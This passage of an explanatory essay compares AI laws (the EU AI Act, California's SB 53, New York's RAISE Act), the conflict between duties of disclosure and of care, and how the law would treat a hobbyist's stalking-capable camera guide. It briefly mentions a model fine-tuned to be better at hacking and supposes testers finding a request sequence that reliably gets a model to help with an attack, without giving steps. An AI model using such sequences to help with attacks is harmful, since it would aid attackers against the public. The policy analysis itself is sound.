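These duties are unlikely to apply to people who build AI systems at home. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, somebody who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁴. A gaming card performing 100 trillion operations a second would need about 317 years to reach it.

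California and New York require documentation only from developers of the largest models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | General-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Large developers, much as in California |
| Start | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
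| What the public gets | A summary of the training data | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | A safety framework and related disclosures |
| Open-weight models | Partly exempt below the systemic-risk level | No exemption | No exemption |
| Sensitive details | Regulators must keep them confidential | Companies may redact them | Companies may redact them |

All of these thresholds are based on computing power, which is easier to measure than danger. They could miss a model like GLM-5.3, which extra training made much better at hacking.

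California allows companies to redact trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. These rules are stricter than the voluntary redactions in METR's report because a company that misleads the public about catastrophic risk can face a civil penalty. However, readers still cannot check the redactions.

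California's law also includes a form of the marginal-risk test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information a model gives out if people can find substantially similar information from a source other than an AI model. Build guides and other published instructions can therefore lower the risk a company has to report. If somebody posts a dangerous procedure on a website, the risk from a model repeating it may no longer count under the law, although the model may make the procedure much easier to follow.

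### When disclosure and care conflict

A law can give companies a duty to disclose dangers or a duty of care, which requires them to reduce those dangers. California's legislature tried to impose a duty of care in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required large developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report on them.

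A company can obey a disclosure law while taking little care, for example by publishing a plan with weak safeguards, following it exactly and describing the results honestly. Supporters of disclosure can reply that customers, journalists and legislators will then have evidence to use against the company. But these groups will put pressure on the company only if they read the plan and care about it, and Tang and colleagues' interviews with developers suggest that few users read the sections on risk.

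A company can also take more care by disclosing less. If its testers find a sequence of requests that reliably gets a model to help with an attack, publishing the sequence would let outsiders confirm the fault but would also give attackers instructions. The company can fix a hosted model before publishing, but old copies of an open-weight model will keep the fault permanently, so waiting does not make publication safe.

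Honest documentation can also create evidence against its author. A company that documents a danger and releases the model anyway cannot easily argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable. A company that never looked for dangers has less to explain, unless the law requires testing, as the EU does for models with systemic risk. Someone writing a camera guide has a similar incentive to leave out a warning about stalking. Under the reasoning in *Rice*, leaving it out would be a mistake, because a sincere warning is evidence against an intent to help stalkers. A disclaimer that nobody could take seriously, like the one in *Hit Man*, would not have the same effect.

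### Publishers, hosts and readers in different countries

A guide's author, its host and someone who misuses it may each be in a different country. The British offence applies to anyone who possesses banned guidance in England, but it is of little use against an author in a country where the guidance is legal. American export rules can stop some transfers from the United States but cannot make a Chinese company withdraw weights it has published.

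The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) started a project on this gap with *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), which argued that people often reduce the problem to armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons. The project planned to study two routes in detail, converting commercial drones for combat and using open-source language models maliciously. It would then examine whether export controls and arms agreements could address them, and where national enforcement and jurisdiction fall short.

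It makes sense to separate the two routes because they need different controls: customs officers can stop a shipment of drone parts, but people can download a language model from another country. UNIDIR's *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (2026), published in November, concludes that policy responses have not kept pace with innovation as open-source AI spreads among malicious non-state groups.

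UNIDIR deals with international security, so even a successful agreement on its terms might do nothing about domestic stalking. Governments would also find it hard to agree on face matching, because a tool for identifying police officers could be considered misuse in Hong Kong and public accountability in Los Angeles.

### How the laws would treat a hobbyist's guide

None of these laws is likely to stop an American hobbyist from posting a free guide to building a camera that detects people without identifying them. The guide has nothing to do with explosives, most export rules don't cover public posts, and the documentation duties apply to people who develop models.

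Adding face matching to the camera changes little legally for the author, although a reader who builds it in Illinois or the EU could break privacy law. The author's legal risk rises if they advertise the camera as a way to follow a former partner, because a victim could then use *Rice* to argue that the author meant to help stalkers. That argument would be new, since *Rice* concerned murder and a publisher that had conceded its intent.

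A private conversation could create more legal risk for the author than the guide itself. If a reader writes that he wants to know when his former wife comes home, and the author helps him adjust the camera, the author is helping a particular person with a plan the author knows about. Stalking can be a federal crime, and federal law punishes people who intentionally help someone commit a federal crime. The deepfake project's refusal to support users who admitted making pornography was therefore sensible legally as well as ethically.

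The EU's AI Act probably would not apply to the hobbyist either, because it mostly covers people who supply AI as part of a commercial activity or use it professionally. The Act bans AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, even if the systems are released as open source. A company that sold a camera with a face gallery made this way would be at much greater legal risk than someone whose guide left readers to add their own photographs.

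The law is less clear on whether an installer creates duties that a written guide does not. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that a publisher was not liable to two people who became critically ill after relying on its encyclopedia of mushrooms. The court treated the book's contents as ideas, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might count as a product. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, similarly treats software as a product, but not information or bare source code. It exempts free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

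Both approaches could make a company that sells an installer liable for a fault, such as a camera that exposes its owner's footage to strangers. They are a poor fit for stalking because product liability depends on a defect, and a camera that correctly reports when the victim comes home is working as designed.
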